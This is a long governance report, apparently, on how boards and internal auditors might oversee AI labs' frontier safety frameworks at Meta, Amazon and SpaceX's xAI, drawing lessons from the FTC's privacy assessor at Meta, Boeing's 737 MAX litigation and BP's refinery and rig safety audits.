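Some of the drop is due to timing, because audit committees are busiest when the annual accounts are due, and one merged meeting can cover the work of two. Still, three directors now cover the accounts, tax, cybersecurity, children's safety, European privacy and competition law, the privacy order and generative AI. They are Nancy Killefer, a former McKinsey partner who chairs the committee, Peggy Alford, the chief financial officer of eBay, and Arnold.

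### The assessor that a regulator imposed

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, accused Facebook (now Meta) of violating a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their data. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in April 2020 and runs for 20 years.

The 2012 order had already required an outside assessment every two years, but these assessments had a poor record. *The New York Times* reported in April 2018 that the accounting firm PwC had judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. Facebook had learned in December 2015, within that period, that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users.

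The FTC's 2020 order requires the assessor to determine whether Meta has put its privacy programme into effect, judge how well it works and identify its gaps. The assessor must gather its own evidence through sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on what managers assert. The first assessment covered the programme's first 180 days, and each later one covers two years. The FTC has a say in choosing the assessor and can use the results.

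The Audit & Privacy Committee's charter repeats much of the order's detail. Meta's managers propose an assessor, the committee approves or rejects the proposal, and only a majority of the committee can remove the assessor. The committee must periodically review the assessor's business ties to Meta. Every quarter, the assessor briefs the committee on work in progress and on privacy risks, including those raised earlier that persist, and then meets with it without managers present. After each two-year assessment, the committee reviews the findings with the assessor and then examines managers' plans to address them.

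The order also protects the committee's members from Mark Zuckerberg, who is Meta's chairman and chief executive and controls a majority of its votes. The board can appoint or remove a committee member only if another committee of independent directors recommends it. Zuckerberg could still use his votes to replace directors at an annual meeting, though he would have to do so in public.

The charter treats three of the committee's subjects very differently.

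| Subject | Independent check named in the charter | When the committee hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | External auditor | Every quarter and at year end |
| Privacy programme | Outside assessor | Every quarter, with a full assessment every two years |
| Generative AI | None | No interval stated, apart from a yearly review of legal compliance in general |

Internal audit may check all three, since the charter does not limit its scope. Meta's privacy pages state that internal audit provides "independent assurance on the overall health of our privacy programme". By Meta's account, its internal auditors already work well outside financial reporting, in a field where they need technical help, alongside an outside assessor. That makes an audit of the lab's safeguards easier to imagine, though the statement does not show how deep the privacy work goes.

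In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the order, citing gaps and weaknesses that the assessor had identified, and proposed tighter restrictions. Meta contested this. An internal audit report with the same findings would have gone to managers and perhaps to the committee, and the FTC might never have seen it.

The order does not cover most of what a safety framework covers. It protects information about users, so an assessor could reasonably ask how Meta uses people's posts to train models, but not whether the finished model can help someone build a weapon. The FTC also had years of complaints and a previous order to draw on when it specified what a privacy programme must contain. A regulator that wanted a similar assessor for AI safety would first have to decide what standards the assessor should test against, and the PwC episode suggests that it should be strict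 about the evidence.

### Who checks Meta's safety framework

Meta announced its current framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* in April 2026, along with a safety report on its Muse Spark model. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta rates each frontier model's risk before safeguards as critical, high, or moderate or lower. It may release a model rated critical or high only after safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.

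The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him, make the main decisions. They assign the rating together. One part of the framework lets either of them approve a release, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. An auditor who found a release with only the director's signature would have to settle which rule applied before calling it a breach. Under either rule, the decision stays within the chain of command of the executive responsible for building the models.

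Meta describes a "Lines of Defense" model and an "internal governance function" that periodically reviews risk management practices and provides "compliance oversight for product teams". Meta does not identify the function as internal audit in that passage. Overseeing product teams' compliance is second-line work, but a periodic review could belong to the second or third line. If the function is internal audit, it should not supervise the teams it audits.

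Employees who think Meta has broken the framework will be able to report it confidentially, under a protocol that Meta was still developing when it published the text. The Chief AI Officer and his Director of Alignment and Risk will both receive every report, as will the internal governance function. Someone who believes the Chief AI Officer waived a required test would be reporting it, in part, to him. Meta's promise of protection from retaliation helps, but the directors also need to receive reports directly. The Audit & Privacy Committee already oversees anonymous complaints about accounting, securities law and the code of conduct, and could take on these reports by adding one line to its charter.

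Meta's framework is clearer than Microsoft's on small live trials. Meta must make a preliminary assessment before it tries a new model on a percentage of users if the model is "reasonably likely" to be more capable in the dangerous areas than models it has already tried or released. A rule like this would have applied to Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 in India. The rule's weakness is that someone has to judge the model's likely abilities before the assessment, and that person may well be on the team that wants to run the trial. Auditors could ask who made the judgement, and when, for each trial that received no assessment.

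Microsoft's framework is more precise than Meta's about modified models. Microsoft sets its threshold at a third of the original model's computing. Meta's framework refers only to a "substantial increase" in computing, and models with "non-material" changes keep the rating of the model they started from. Two auditors applying Meta's terms could disagree about the same fine-tuned model.

Meta also requires a risk review for launches across the company. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026) describes how AI now fills in documentation for these reviews, brings up the relevant legal requirements and flags possible problems. Michel Protti is Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, so he is assessing his own programme. He argues that AI makes reviews faster and more accurate, and it may also catch launches that nobody would have submitted.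 But an auditor usually treats a completed form as evidence that a person considered the question. When software has written the first draft, the auditor needs to know what the reviewer changed and how long the review took. The auditor could also take a sample of forms with no edits and examine them more closely.

### Amazon

Amazon develops its Nova models in its own AI division, which has no separate board. It also holds a minority stake in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Amazon's internal auditors can examine Nova's release records because the division is part of the group, but they would need a contractual right to examine anything at Anthropic, which Amazon does not control.

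Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025. That version sets thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for offensive cyber operations and for automated AI research. If a model crosses one, the evaluators report it to the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the safeguards before launch. The chief security officer is a useful reader of the report because he does not run the team that built the model. He is still a manager, though, and the process is a management control.

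Amazon's Audit Committee oversees internal audit. In 2024 shareholders rejected a proposal for a new board committee on AI, which Amazon's directors had opposed because they considered the board's existing oversight sufficient. Alphabet's board gave a similar answer to Proposal 12 two years later. If Amazon's proposal had passed, the new committee might have had the same problem as Microsoft's, which is responsible for AI but has no auditors reporting to it.

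### How xAI became part of SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired X.AI Holdings on 2 February 2026. X.AI Holdings owned xAI, which develops the Grok models, and the social network X, which xAI had bought in March 2025. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that the business had billions of dollars in debt and faced growing attention from regulators after its chatbot spread sexualised images. Unlike the divisions at Meta and Amazon, xAI entered the group as a separate company with its own liabilities.

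SpaceX shares began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June 2026, according to WXXI News' *SpaceX stock lifts off, rising above its IPO price* (2026). The company raised about $75 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the offering. This makes SpaceX a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Controlled companies are exempt from some governance requirements, including having a majority of independent directors, and SpaceX intends to use some of these exemptions. Meta qualifies for the same exemptions but has chosen to have a mostly independent board.

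The exemptions do not cover the audit committee. A newly listed company needs one independent member on the committee when it lists, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year, which for SpaceX means by June 2027. SpaceX's board decides whether to have an internal audit function, as at the other Nasdaq companies.

xAI's own Risk Management Framework, in its version of August 2025, provided for "risk owners" who would be responsible for particular dangers, and for staff to report breaches anonymously. xAI wrote it before it had a listed parent, so it could not have assigned any role to SpaceX's auditors or directors.

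### When Sarbanes-Oxley reaches xAI

Under the SEC's rules, a newly listed company's first annual report may leave out both management's assessment of its financial controls and the external auditor's opinion on them, provided that the company discloses the omission. The second report has to include management's assessment. These rules apply to SpaceX, whose financial year follows the calendar year.

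| Date | Event | Duty under Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI | No assessment of controls, because SpaceX is still private |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX shares start trading | Chief executive and chief financial officer certify each quarterly report from the first one on |
| Early 2027 | Annual report for 2026 | May omit management's assessment and the auditor's opinion on controls |
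| Early 2028 | Annual report for 2027 | Management's assessment required, and under current rules the auditor's opinion too |

Under the SEC's May 2026 proposal, SpaceX's external auditor would not have to give that opinion until 2031 at the earliest. Until then, nobody outside the company would have to test its managers' conclusion.

Acquisitions have a separate form of relief. A company that buys a business late in the year may have no time to examine its controls before the year ends. SEC staff guidance, last revised in 2007, therefore lets management leave the acquired business out of its assessment, on three conditions:

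1. The company names the business it has left out and states how large it is in relation to the group's accounts.
2. The exclusion lasts no more than one year from the purchase.
3. The business is missing from no more than one annual assessment.

For example, a group with a December year end that buys a lab in October 2026 could exclude it from the 2026 assessment but would have to include it in the 2027 one. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Next Web, and could use the same relief.

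SpaceX probably cannot leave xAI out of its first assessment of internal controls. That assessment will describe the controls as they stood on 31 December 2027, almost 23 months after SpaceX acquired xAI and so past the one-year limit. The SEC staff also wrote the guidance for ordinary purchases, whereas Musk controlled both companies before the merger. Accounting rules treat a deal between companies under common control as a reorganisation, which is why SpaceX restated its past accounts to include the results of xAI and X. The testers will have to cover the lab's payroll, computing contracts and debts in the first round.

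SpaceX's first assessment of its financial controls is bad timing for anyone hoping for a safety audit of xAI. Before a first assessment, a company has to document its financial controls, test them and repair the ones that fail, and internal auditors usually do much of that work. SpaceX has to do this for rockets, satellites, a social network and an AI lab at once. Its audit committee could put Grok's release tests on an early audit plan, but auditing them would compete for staff with work that has a legal deadline.

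## Boeing: board oversight of aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had left that software out of the pilots' manual.

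Technology groups' published charters and frameworks describe who should tell the directors about a risk. A lawsuit by Boeing's shareholders against its directors made public some of what a board actually received about the safety of its main product. The fullest account is in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, an opinion that Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery issued on 7 September 2021. Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets its directors' duties.

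### The duty to oversee

Directors of a Delaware company must make a good faith effort to set up a system to inform them about the risks central to the business, and must then pay attention to the information they receive. Lawyers call suits over this duty Caremark claims, after a 1996 case. Directors can breach the duty by never trying to set up a reporting system, or by having one and consciously ignoring it.

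Shareholders rarely win such cases, because they have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Gross negligence does not count, nor does a clumsy or inadequate effort. In June 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a claim go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. The court thought this could amount to bad faith at a company whose only business was ice cream.

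The 2021 Boeing opinion decided whether a shareholder suit could proceed, and is not a verdict. The shareholders had brought a derivative suit, on the company's behalf, the same kind that led Alphabet to create its Risk and Compliance Committee. A company's board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, so the shareholders first had to show that most of Boeing's directors could not judge the matter impartially because they faced a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. No witness had testified, and at this stage a judge takes the specific facts in the complaint as true and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour.

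The complaint relied heavily on minutes and presentations that shareholders had obtained under a Delaware law letting them inspect company records. If these contained no record of a safety discussion, the judge could infer that the board had not held one. This is a fair inference about a large company that keeps careful minutes, though directors also talk outside meetings. In the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that the court had seen only a "partial record" and said they were confident about what the full record would show. The case settled before a trial could test that claim.

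### What reached the directors before the first crash

Boeing's Audit Committee had the widest responsibility for risk. It reviewed how the company assessed and managed risk in general, and oversaw financial reporting and legal compliance. It received regular reports from the senior vice president who ran the Office of Internal Governance and Administration, which combined corporate audit with ethics and compliance. A safety problem could therefore have reached independent directors through the office responsible for internal audit.

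Boeing's Audit Committee does not appear to have overseen aircraft safety. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, the committee's charter did not mention safety, the committee concentrated on financial risks, and its yearly updates on compliance risk did not cover safety. No other board committee was responsible for it, although airlines such as Southwest and Delta had board committees for safety. The full board had no regular agenda item on the subject. Managers sent the directors occasional reports, which the judge described as ad hoc and limited to favourable or strategic information.

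Managers below the board knew more about safety problems than the directors did. The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had called the result catastrophic. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737, urged the head of the programme to shut down the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. The judge concluded from the complaint that managers had seen warning signs that never reached the board.

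The directors argued that quality and safety came up when they discussed production and development, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, was certifying the aircraft. The judge did not accept a regulator's approval as a substitute for the board's own reporting system.

Boeing's Audit Committee was responsible for risk in general, as Alphabet's is for "major risk exposures". Boeing also had an established audit function and a senior executive who reported regularly to independent directors, yet aircraft safety did not get onto the committee's agenda. The court record shows what the directors received, but not everything that Boeing's auditors examined. The auditors may have audited engineering or factory work and reported the results only to managers.

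### Between the two crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the board depended on what managers told it. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors by email in November 2018 that the aircraft was safe, and disputed press reports that Boeing had withheld information about the software. The directors first discussed the crash in an optional call on 23 November, 25 days after it happened. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, the board considered its own investigation but decided to wait until regulators had finished theirs or the directors thought one appropriate.

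The judge found that the Lion Air crash was a red flag, and that the complaint supported a claim that the directors had ignored it. On the facts alleged, they had treated the crash as a publicity and legal problem and had not looked into whether the aircraft was safe. Plaintiffs in such suits usually struggle most to show what directors knew, but here some of the evidence came from the directors themselves. David Calhoun, the lead independent director and later chief executive, had told journalists that the board met quickly after the crash and considered grounding the fleet. The board's documents contradicted him. The judge took the false account as a sign that the directors knew what they should have done.

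Boeing's directors could have asked whether the company had followed its own procedures when it assessed how the new software might fail, a question that did not depend on the cause of the crash. Internal auditors could have started on it within days, with help from engineers outside the 737 programme. The board had some reason to leave the crash itself to the official investigators, who had the wreckage and the flight recorders.

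### The new committee and the settlement

In April 2019 the board set up a temporary committee to review how Boeing designed and developed its aircraft. In August, on that committee's recommendation, the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. The company then set up a Product and Services Safety organisation, which reports to the Aerospace Safety Committee and the chief engineer.

The shareholders and directors agreed to settle in November 2021, two months after the opinion. The directors' insurers would pay Boeing $237.5 million, less legal fees. The main changes to governance, as described by Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by one of the shareholders' law firms, and by The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit*, were these:

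1. Boeing would add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety within a year, and would keep at least three directors with relevant expertise.
2. Its bylaws would separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair.
3. An ombudsperson would take employees' safety concerns for five years, including complaints from engineers who inspect and certify Boeing's work on the FAA's behalf.

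Boeing also agreed to detailed requirements for safety reports to the board and the new committee. None of these terms gave internal audit a role. The ombudsperson would report to the Chief Aerospace Safety Officer, who is a manager, so an employee complaining about that officer's decisions would need another way to reach the directors.

The settlement used about 43% of the insurance policies' $550 million limit. Joel Friedlander, who represented the shareholders, explained the settlement at a hearing in February 2022 (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court*, 2022). Boeing put its losses from the 737 MAX at more than $20 billion. To recover anything like that, the shareholders would have had to prove that the directors' bad faith before the first crash had let a defective aircraft into service, which Friedlander thought would be very difficult. He considered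 the claim about the months between the crashes stronger, but it would have brought far smaller damages.

### The door plug accident

On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, at about 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. The supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets, and Boeing workers had removed four bolts from the plug to reach the rivets. They did not record the removal or put the bolts back, and they closed the plug without a quality inspection.

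Shareholders sued the directors again, and the court dismissed the suit on 13 August 2026 (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). The opinion describes a very different board than the earlier case did. The table's first column gives the facts alleged in the earlier case, and its second draws on board records that the court considered in the later one.

| Subject | Before the second crash | 2022 to early 2024 |
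|---|---|---|
| Committee for aircraft safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee, with at least 23 meetings between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| Full board | No regular agenda item | Safety discussed at every meeting |
| Reports from managers | Ad hoc | Regular reports on risks, incidents, rework and staff concerns |
| Audit Committee | Yearly compliance updates that did not cover aircraft safety | Yearly compliance reports that covered aircraft certification and manufacturing records |
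| First response to an accident | Optional call after 25 days | Safety committee met within a day |

The directors now heard about most of the conditions behind the accident. They knew that Boeing had replaced experienced workers with new ones after the pandemic, that Spirit was delivering defective parts, and that workers sometimes certified a manufacturing step incorrectly. Managers reported in 2022 that they were dealing with this last problem through training, simpler instructions and a search for root causes. Shortly before the door plug blew off, directors learned from the 2023 report that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that the work had not yet produced "meaningful improvement".

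The directors may have known much less about the most relevant subject, the records of removed parts. The FAA had taken numerous formal and informal actions over Boeing's rules on removals since 2019. The compliance reports mentioned investigation letters and notices from the FAA, but the shareholders could not show that the directors knew what these were about. Although this helped the directors in court, it is discouraging as a description of oversight, because a director who knows only that a regulator has written cannot tell whether the letter concerns a paperwork dispute or a missing bolt.

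The suit failed because the reports did not amount to evidence of bad faith. Zurn saw "yellow flags" in them. Many were about general manufacturing risks, and many came with details of what managers were doing. Some, including internal audit findings about poor control of tools, had no link to the door plug. The defendants argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". The court's restraint makes sense because directors who could be sued over every candid report would soon ask for fewer of them.

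But the dismissal does not show that the new structure worked, because the court asked whether directors had acted in bad faith. A board can act in good faith and receive excellent reports for years while the factory keeps making the same mistakes. After the accident, FAA auditors listed 97 alleged breaches of requirements at Boeing and Spirit, and the agency capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board attributed the blowout to production failures that it linked to "systemic nonconformance issues". In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes reported that senior managers and other employees had different views of the company's safety culture.

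The reforms seem to have improved the flow of information to the board much more than the work on the factory floor. Much of the information still came from managers describing their own remedies. A director who read that training and new instructions were under way needed to know whether workers now filled in the records correctly, and the surest way to find out was to have someone independent compare the records with the parts on a sample of aircraft. The internal audit findings on tools show that Boeing's auditors examined factory controls by then, but the opinion does not mention a similar audit of removal records. BP is a better case for judging that kind of check because it had separate safety auditors at the parent company.

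### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

Boeing's commercial aircraft business was a division, like Microsoft AI and most of Google DeepMind, so its records belonged to head office. Safety information still did not reach the directors, who had not set up any regular way to receive it. A parent's legal access to a division's records is of little use unless someone at the parent is responsible for requesting them.

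Delaware's duty of board oversight may be weaker for the parent of an AI lab than for Boeing, because it is strongest for risks central to the business, as aircraft safety is for an aircraft maker. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so its directors could argue that the misuse of a model is one risk among many, though that argument gets weaker as Google adds Gemini to more of its products. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington state and SpaceX in Texas, where courts may look to Delaware's cases but do not have to follow them.

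Much of Delaware's case law also separates legal compliance from business risk. Directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, but courts leave them wide discretion over lawful risks. Aviation law sets detailed requirements for aircraft design and manufacture. But if an AI lab skips a test that appears only in its own safety framework, a court could well treat that as a business risk, unless a statute requires the test or the company has misled investors about it.

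Boeing also had a regulator, the FAA, that had to approve its aircraft and could ground them, whereas no American agency has to approve an AI model before release. But FAA oversight did not guarantee safety. The agency delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, and the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

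The larger difference is in the methods. Aircraft engineers list the ways a system can fail, rate how bad each failure would be, and calculate how often it might happen. By convention, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. An auditor can use such an analysis to ask why a system that could push the nose down depended on one sensor. Frontier safety frameworks have no comparable figure, and Microsoft's has no threshold for loss of control. A lab's directors could copy all the committees and reports that Boeing adopted after 2019 and still have no agreed standard for deciding whether the results were good enough.

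## BP: a parent company's safety audits of its refineries and rigs

Boeing's directors had no regular reports on aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes, but the British oil company BP audited the safety of its operations and reported on it to a board committee every year. Its auditors visited each of its five American refineries about every three years to check how the site controlled the risk of fires and explosions. They visited the refinery in Texas City, Texas, in March 2004, and on 23 March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP then rebuilt its safety auditing. In September 2009 a BP team audited the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and seven months later an explosion on the rig killed 11 people.

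Two inquiries into BP's refineries published reports in early 2007. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's U.S. refineries. BP paid for the panel, and its charter barred it from assigning blame. But the panel interviewed more than 700 people, sent its own engineers to inspect refineries, and read years of audit reports. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated the explosion itself in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). BP disagreed with parts of that report but did not elaborate (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*).

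A US subsidiary, BP Products North America, owned the refinery. In practice, BP ran each refinery as a business unit whose manager reported through refining executives to London. Both inquiries focused on the parent company's managers and directors.

### The explosion at Texas City

Workers were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for high-octane petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, and its relief valves released the liquid into a drum with a stack open to the air, a design from the 1950s. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated, and the vapour exploded, probably when it reached an idling pickup truck. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum.

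Engineers call the prevention of such events process safety. It differs from personal safety, which covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one person at a time. BP's managers took its improving injury rates as a sign that the risk of a major accident was also under control. An AI lab could make a similar mistake, since it has plenty of data on everyday faults such as rude or false answers and very little on the disasters that safety frameworks address.

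### How the audits worked

American law requires refineries to audit their compliance with process safety rules every three years. BP staffed these audits mainly with employees from its other sites. They needed at least ten years' experience, but it did not have to include auditing, and BP gave them no formal audit training. The Baker Panel thought auditors need both knowledge of the subject and practice in auditing. It also thought BP's employees tended to bring BP's view of process safety with them, even to refineries where they had never worked.

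An audit team typically spent one working week at a refinery, including the opening and closing meetings. It graded suspected breaches of the law or BP's standards as Priority 1 and suggestions for improvement as Priority 2. The Baker Panel's engineers believed that auditors had graded several breaches at three refineries as Priority 2. At two refineries, the engineers found problems that auditors had probably missed in an earlier audit.

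The Chemical Safety Board concluded that the 2001 and 2004 audits at Texas City focused on management systems and did not verify what workers did. The Baker Panel reported that BP's audit teams spent 60% to 70% of their time checking compliance in the field, mostly by talking with operators, mechanics and contractors. Both accounts can be true, because an auditor can spend days among the equipment confirming that a required procedure exists. The Panel saw no sign that BP used the audits to find out whether its systems were achieving the level of safety it wanted.

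Even so, the auditors reported several of the weaknesses that later contributed to the explosion.

| What auditors reported at Texas City | What happened in the explosion |
|---|---|
| Staff made changes without the required safety review (2001) or before completing it (2004) | BP placed nine trailers near the unit without a review, and contractors occupied a tenth that the unit's superintendent had never approved |
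| Some operating procedures were out of date and did not match practice (2001) | Start-up procedures did not match practice, and operators had come to treat them as optional |
| Many relief valves lacked sizing calculations, a gap known for about ten years (2004) | The drum was too small for the liquid that the relief valves released, and nobody had completed a safety study of the system |
| Tests of critical instruments were overdue (2004) | The tower's level indicator gave a false reading and its high-level alarm failed |

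No finding in either audit named the unit that exploded, and the important items in a long list are much easier to pick out after an accident. But both audits covered the unit. In 2001 the auditors looked at its hazard studies and incident investigations, and in 2004 they also looked at its procedures and mechanical condition.

The audits missed earlier problems at the unit that were not in the files. The unit's stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups. Neither BP nor Amoco, which owned the refinery until the companies merged, had investigated any of this, so an auditor who started with a list of investigations could not have found it. However, the unit's control system had recorded the start-ups, and the Chemical Safety Board examined five years of that data after the explosion.

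### Findings that stayed open

Each refinery decided when to deal with a finding and when the work was complete. Nobody independent of the refinery checked these decisions until the next audit, usually about three years later. BP often corrected problems promptly, but the same kinds of findings kept coming back. The table shows what successive audits, compared by the Baker Panel, reported about overdue inspections and tests.

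| Refinery | Earlier audit | Later audit |
|---|---|---|
| Carson, California | 62 pressure vessels and 650 relief valves (2002) | 166 pressure vessels and 134 relief valves (2005) |
| Cherry Point, Washington | 81 vessels, 37 tanks and 89 safety valves (2002) | Three Priority 1 items from 2002 still open (2005) |
| Texas City, Texas | A "large number" of vessels, tanks, alarms and other equipment (2001) | Vessels, tanks, piping, relief valves and critical instruments, number not given (2004) |
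| Toledo, Ohio | 44 safety valves (2001) | 54 safety valves and 77 protective monitors (2004) |
| Whiting, Indiana | More than 10% of relief valves (2001) | 100 relief valves and 534 critical alarm components (2003) |

At Carson, the backlog of valves fell by about four fifths while the backlog of vessels more than doubled. This fits a pattern the Baker Panel described, in which BP made a concerted effort to clear overdue items but did not fix what was causing the delays, so the backlog grew again.

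Some findings were marked as closed although the problems had not been fixed. In 2002 auditors reported that Cherry Point had not tested the firefighting water supply in two units. The refinery marked the finding as closed, but the 2005 auditors found that it still had not done the tests. They wrote that it had closed the finding "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance".

BP's group internal audit function, which was separate from the safety audit teams, reviewed the results of the company's wider health, safety and environmental audits. In March 2004 it reported that BP's processes for completing the resulting actions were weak and that leaders were not paying enough attention to them. In a second report, in August 2005, it found that managers faced few consequences for failing to act, and that some sites saw the audits as a "check-box" exercise.

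Internal audit also reviewed safety management in the refining and marketing business in 2004. Managers accepted its finding and promised to clear a "significant backlog" of overdue actions by 1 April 2005. The explosion happened nine days before that deadline. In mid-2005 BP's refining business still had 2,378 open items, almost 32% of them overdue.

A board might reasonably want its internal auditors to check the specialists' audits of an AI lab and tell senior managers whether anyone acts on the results. BP's internal auditors did this well, but the backlog remained, so good internal auditing was not enough.

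### What reached the parent's board

The safety auditors' reports went to the refinery's manager and local safety staff. The head of refining and marketing sometimes received a summary, a few times a year. Separately, each refinery manager wrote an annual assurance report, and staff at each level combined these into a shorter one for the level above. The report that reached the head of refining and marketing no longer showed results for individual refineries. A group-wide summary then went to the Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee of the parent's board.

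The committee did hear about serious problems. Its reports for 2002 and 2003 described failures to follow BP's own standards, and the report for 2004 said there had been no material improvement in the "widespread tolerance of non-compliance with basic HSE rules" (health, safety and environment). As at Danske Bank, the reports also described what managers were doing about the problems. The committee had no independent way of knowing whether those actions worked.

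It also received the wrong measures of safety. The 2002 report said managers would monitor overdue inspections and leaks, but none of the later reports gave the results. The 2003 report instead cited a fall in major incidents from 63 to 37. The Baker Panel considered this a poor measure, because the number of rare accidents can change from year to year by chance. The report for 2005 described BP's safety performance as consistent with its improving trend, "excluding the Texas City incident".

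The Baker Panel concluded that executives either did not receive information pointing to problems at particular refineries or did not respond to it effectively. It judged BP's board against best practice rather than the law, and found that the directors had not ensured that managers set up an effective process safety system. The panel never met the directors, so it relied on the committee's reports, parts of its minutes and interviews with managers. The Chemical Safety Board concluded more bluntly that BP's board had not provided effective oversight and had no member responsible for checking the company's efforts to prevent major accidents. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said that executives and BP's board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" the safety audits, according to Claims Journal (2007).

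### What BP built in response

BP moved safety audits out of the refining business and into a new group function called Safety and Operations. Under the plan BP gave the Baker Panel, all the auditors would have external training and about half would come from outside the company. After several days of preparation, they would spend ten days on fieldwork at a site instead of a week, and would use deep sampling to check whether workers followed procedures. They would also verify that sites had closed the audit findings. Group internal audit would review the new team's work once a year.

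The plan took overdue findings up to the group chief executive but no further. The Baker Panel wanted the directors to have their own source of information, so it recommended that they hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report to them annually on BP's progress. In 2007 the board appointed L. Duane Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips refining executive who had sat on the Panel. He reported to the board's safety committee, which BP renamed the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee. Wilson knew the recommendations well, but he was judging BP against advice he had helped to write. He monitored the five American refineries but not drilling.

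There is some evidence that BP still had trouble fixing problems after they were identified. In October 2009 the federal workplace safety agency proposed fines of $87.4 million at Texas City, mostly because it believed BP had failed to correct hazards as promised after the explosion. BP contested this, but in August 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million. The agency had again examined the site itself, so its view carries more weight than BP's descriptions of its new system.

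### The audit of the Deepwater Horizon

BP operated the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, but the contractor Transocean owned the rig that drilled it, the Deepwater Horizon, and employed most of the drilling crew. BP's drilling business had its own team for auditing the rigs it hired. The team examined the Deepwater Horizon in January 2008 and again in September 2009.

The auditors found 390 overdue maintenance jobs, which they estimated would take 3,545 hours. Parts of the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed meant to seal the well in an emergency, were past the recommended date for recertification. The auditors also found that Transocean had reported some of the 2008 findings as closed, but either it had not fixed the problems properly or the equipment had since deteriorated again. BP had not verified the repairs. The failure was similar to the one at Cherry Point, except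 that another company was now recording the repairs. BP and Transocean were still working through the new findings in 2010.

On 20 April 2010 gas from the well reached the rig and exploded. The main inquiries blamed a failed cement seal, a pressure test that BP and Transocean staff misread, and the crew's slow response to the first signs of gas. The blowout preventer then failed to seal the well. BP's own investigators saw possible weaknesses in how Transocean had tested and maintained the preventer, so some of the auditors' concerns were relevant to the disaster. However, clearing the maintenance backlog alone probably would not have prevented the disaster.

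The rig audit mostly covered Transocean's equipment. BP's engineers made several of the decisions that led to the blowout, but they made them onshore, where an audit of the rig could not cover them. A presidential commission concluded in January 2011 that BP had no adequate way to assess the risks of late changes to its plans for the well. Auditors had reported a similar weakness at Texas City nine years before the blowout.

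It is less clear how far the safety system BP built after Texas City applied to the rig. The crew worked under Transocean's safety management system. Investors later sued BP, alleging it had given the impression that its new system covered all its operations when the system excluded rigs owned by contractors.

BP's internal investigation, published in September 2010, recommended stronger rig audits, with checks that findings had been closed on both BP's own rigs and those it hired. Mark Bly, who led the investigation, was also BP's head of Safety and Operations. He knew the subject, but he was partly examining a system he was responsible for.

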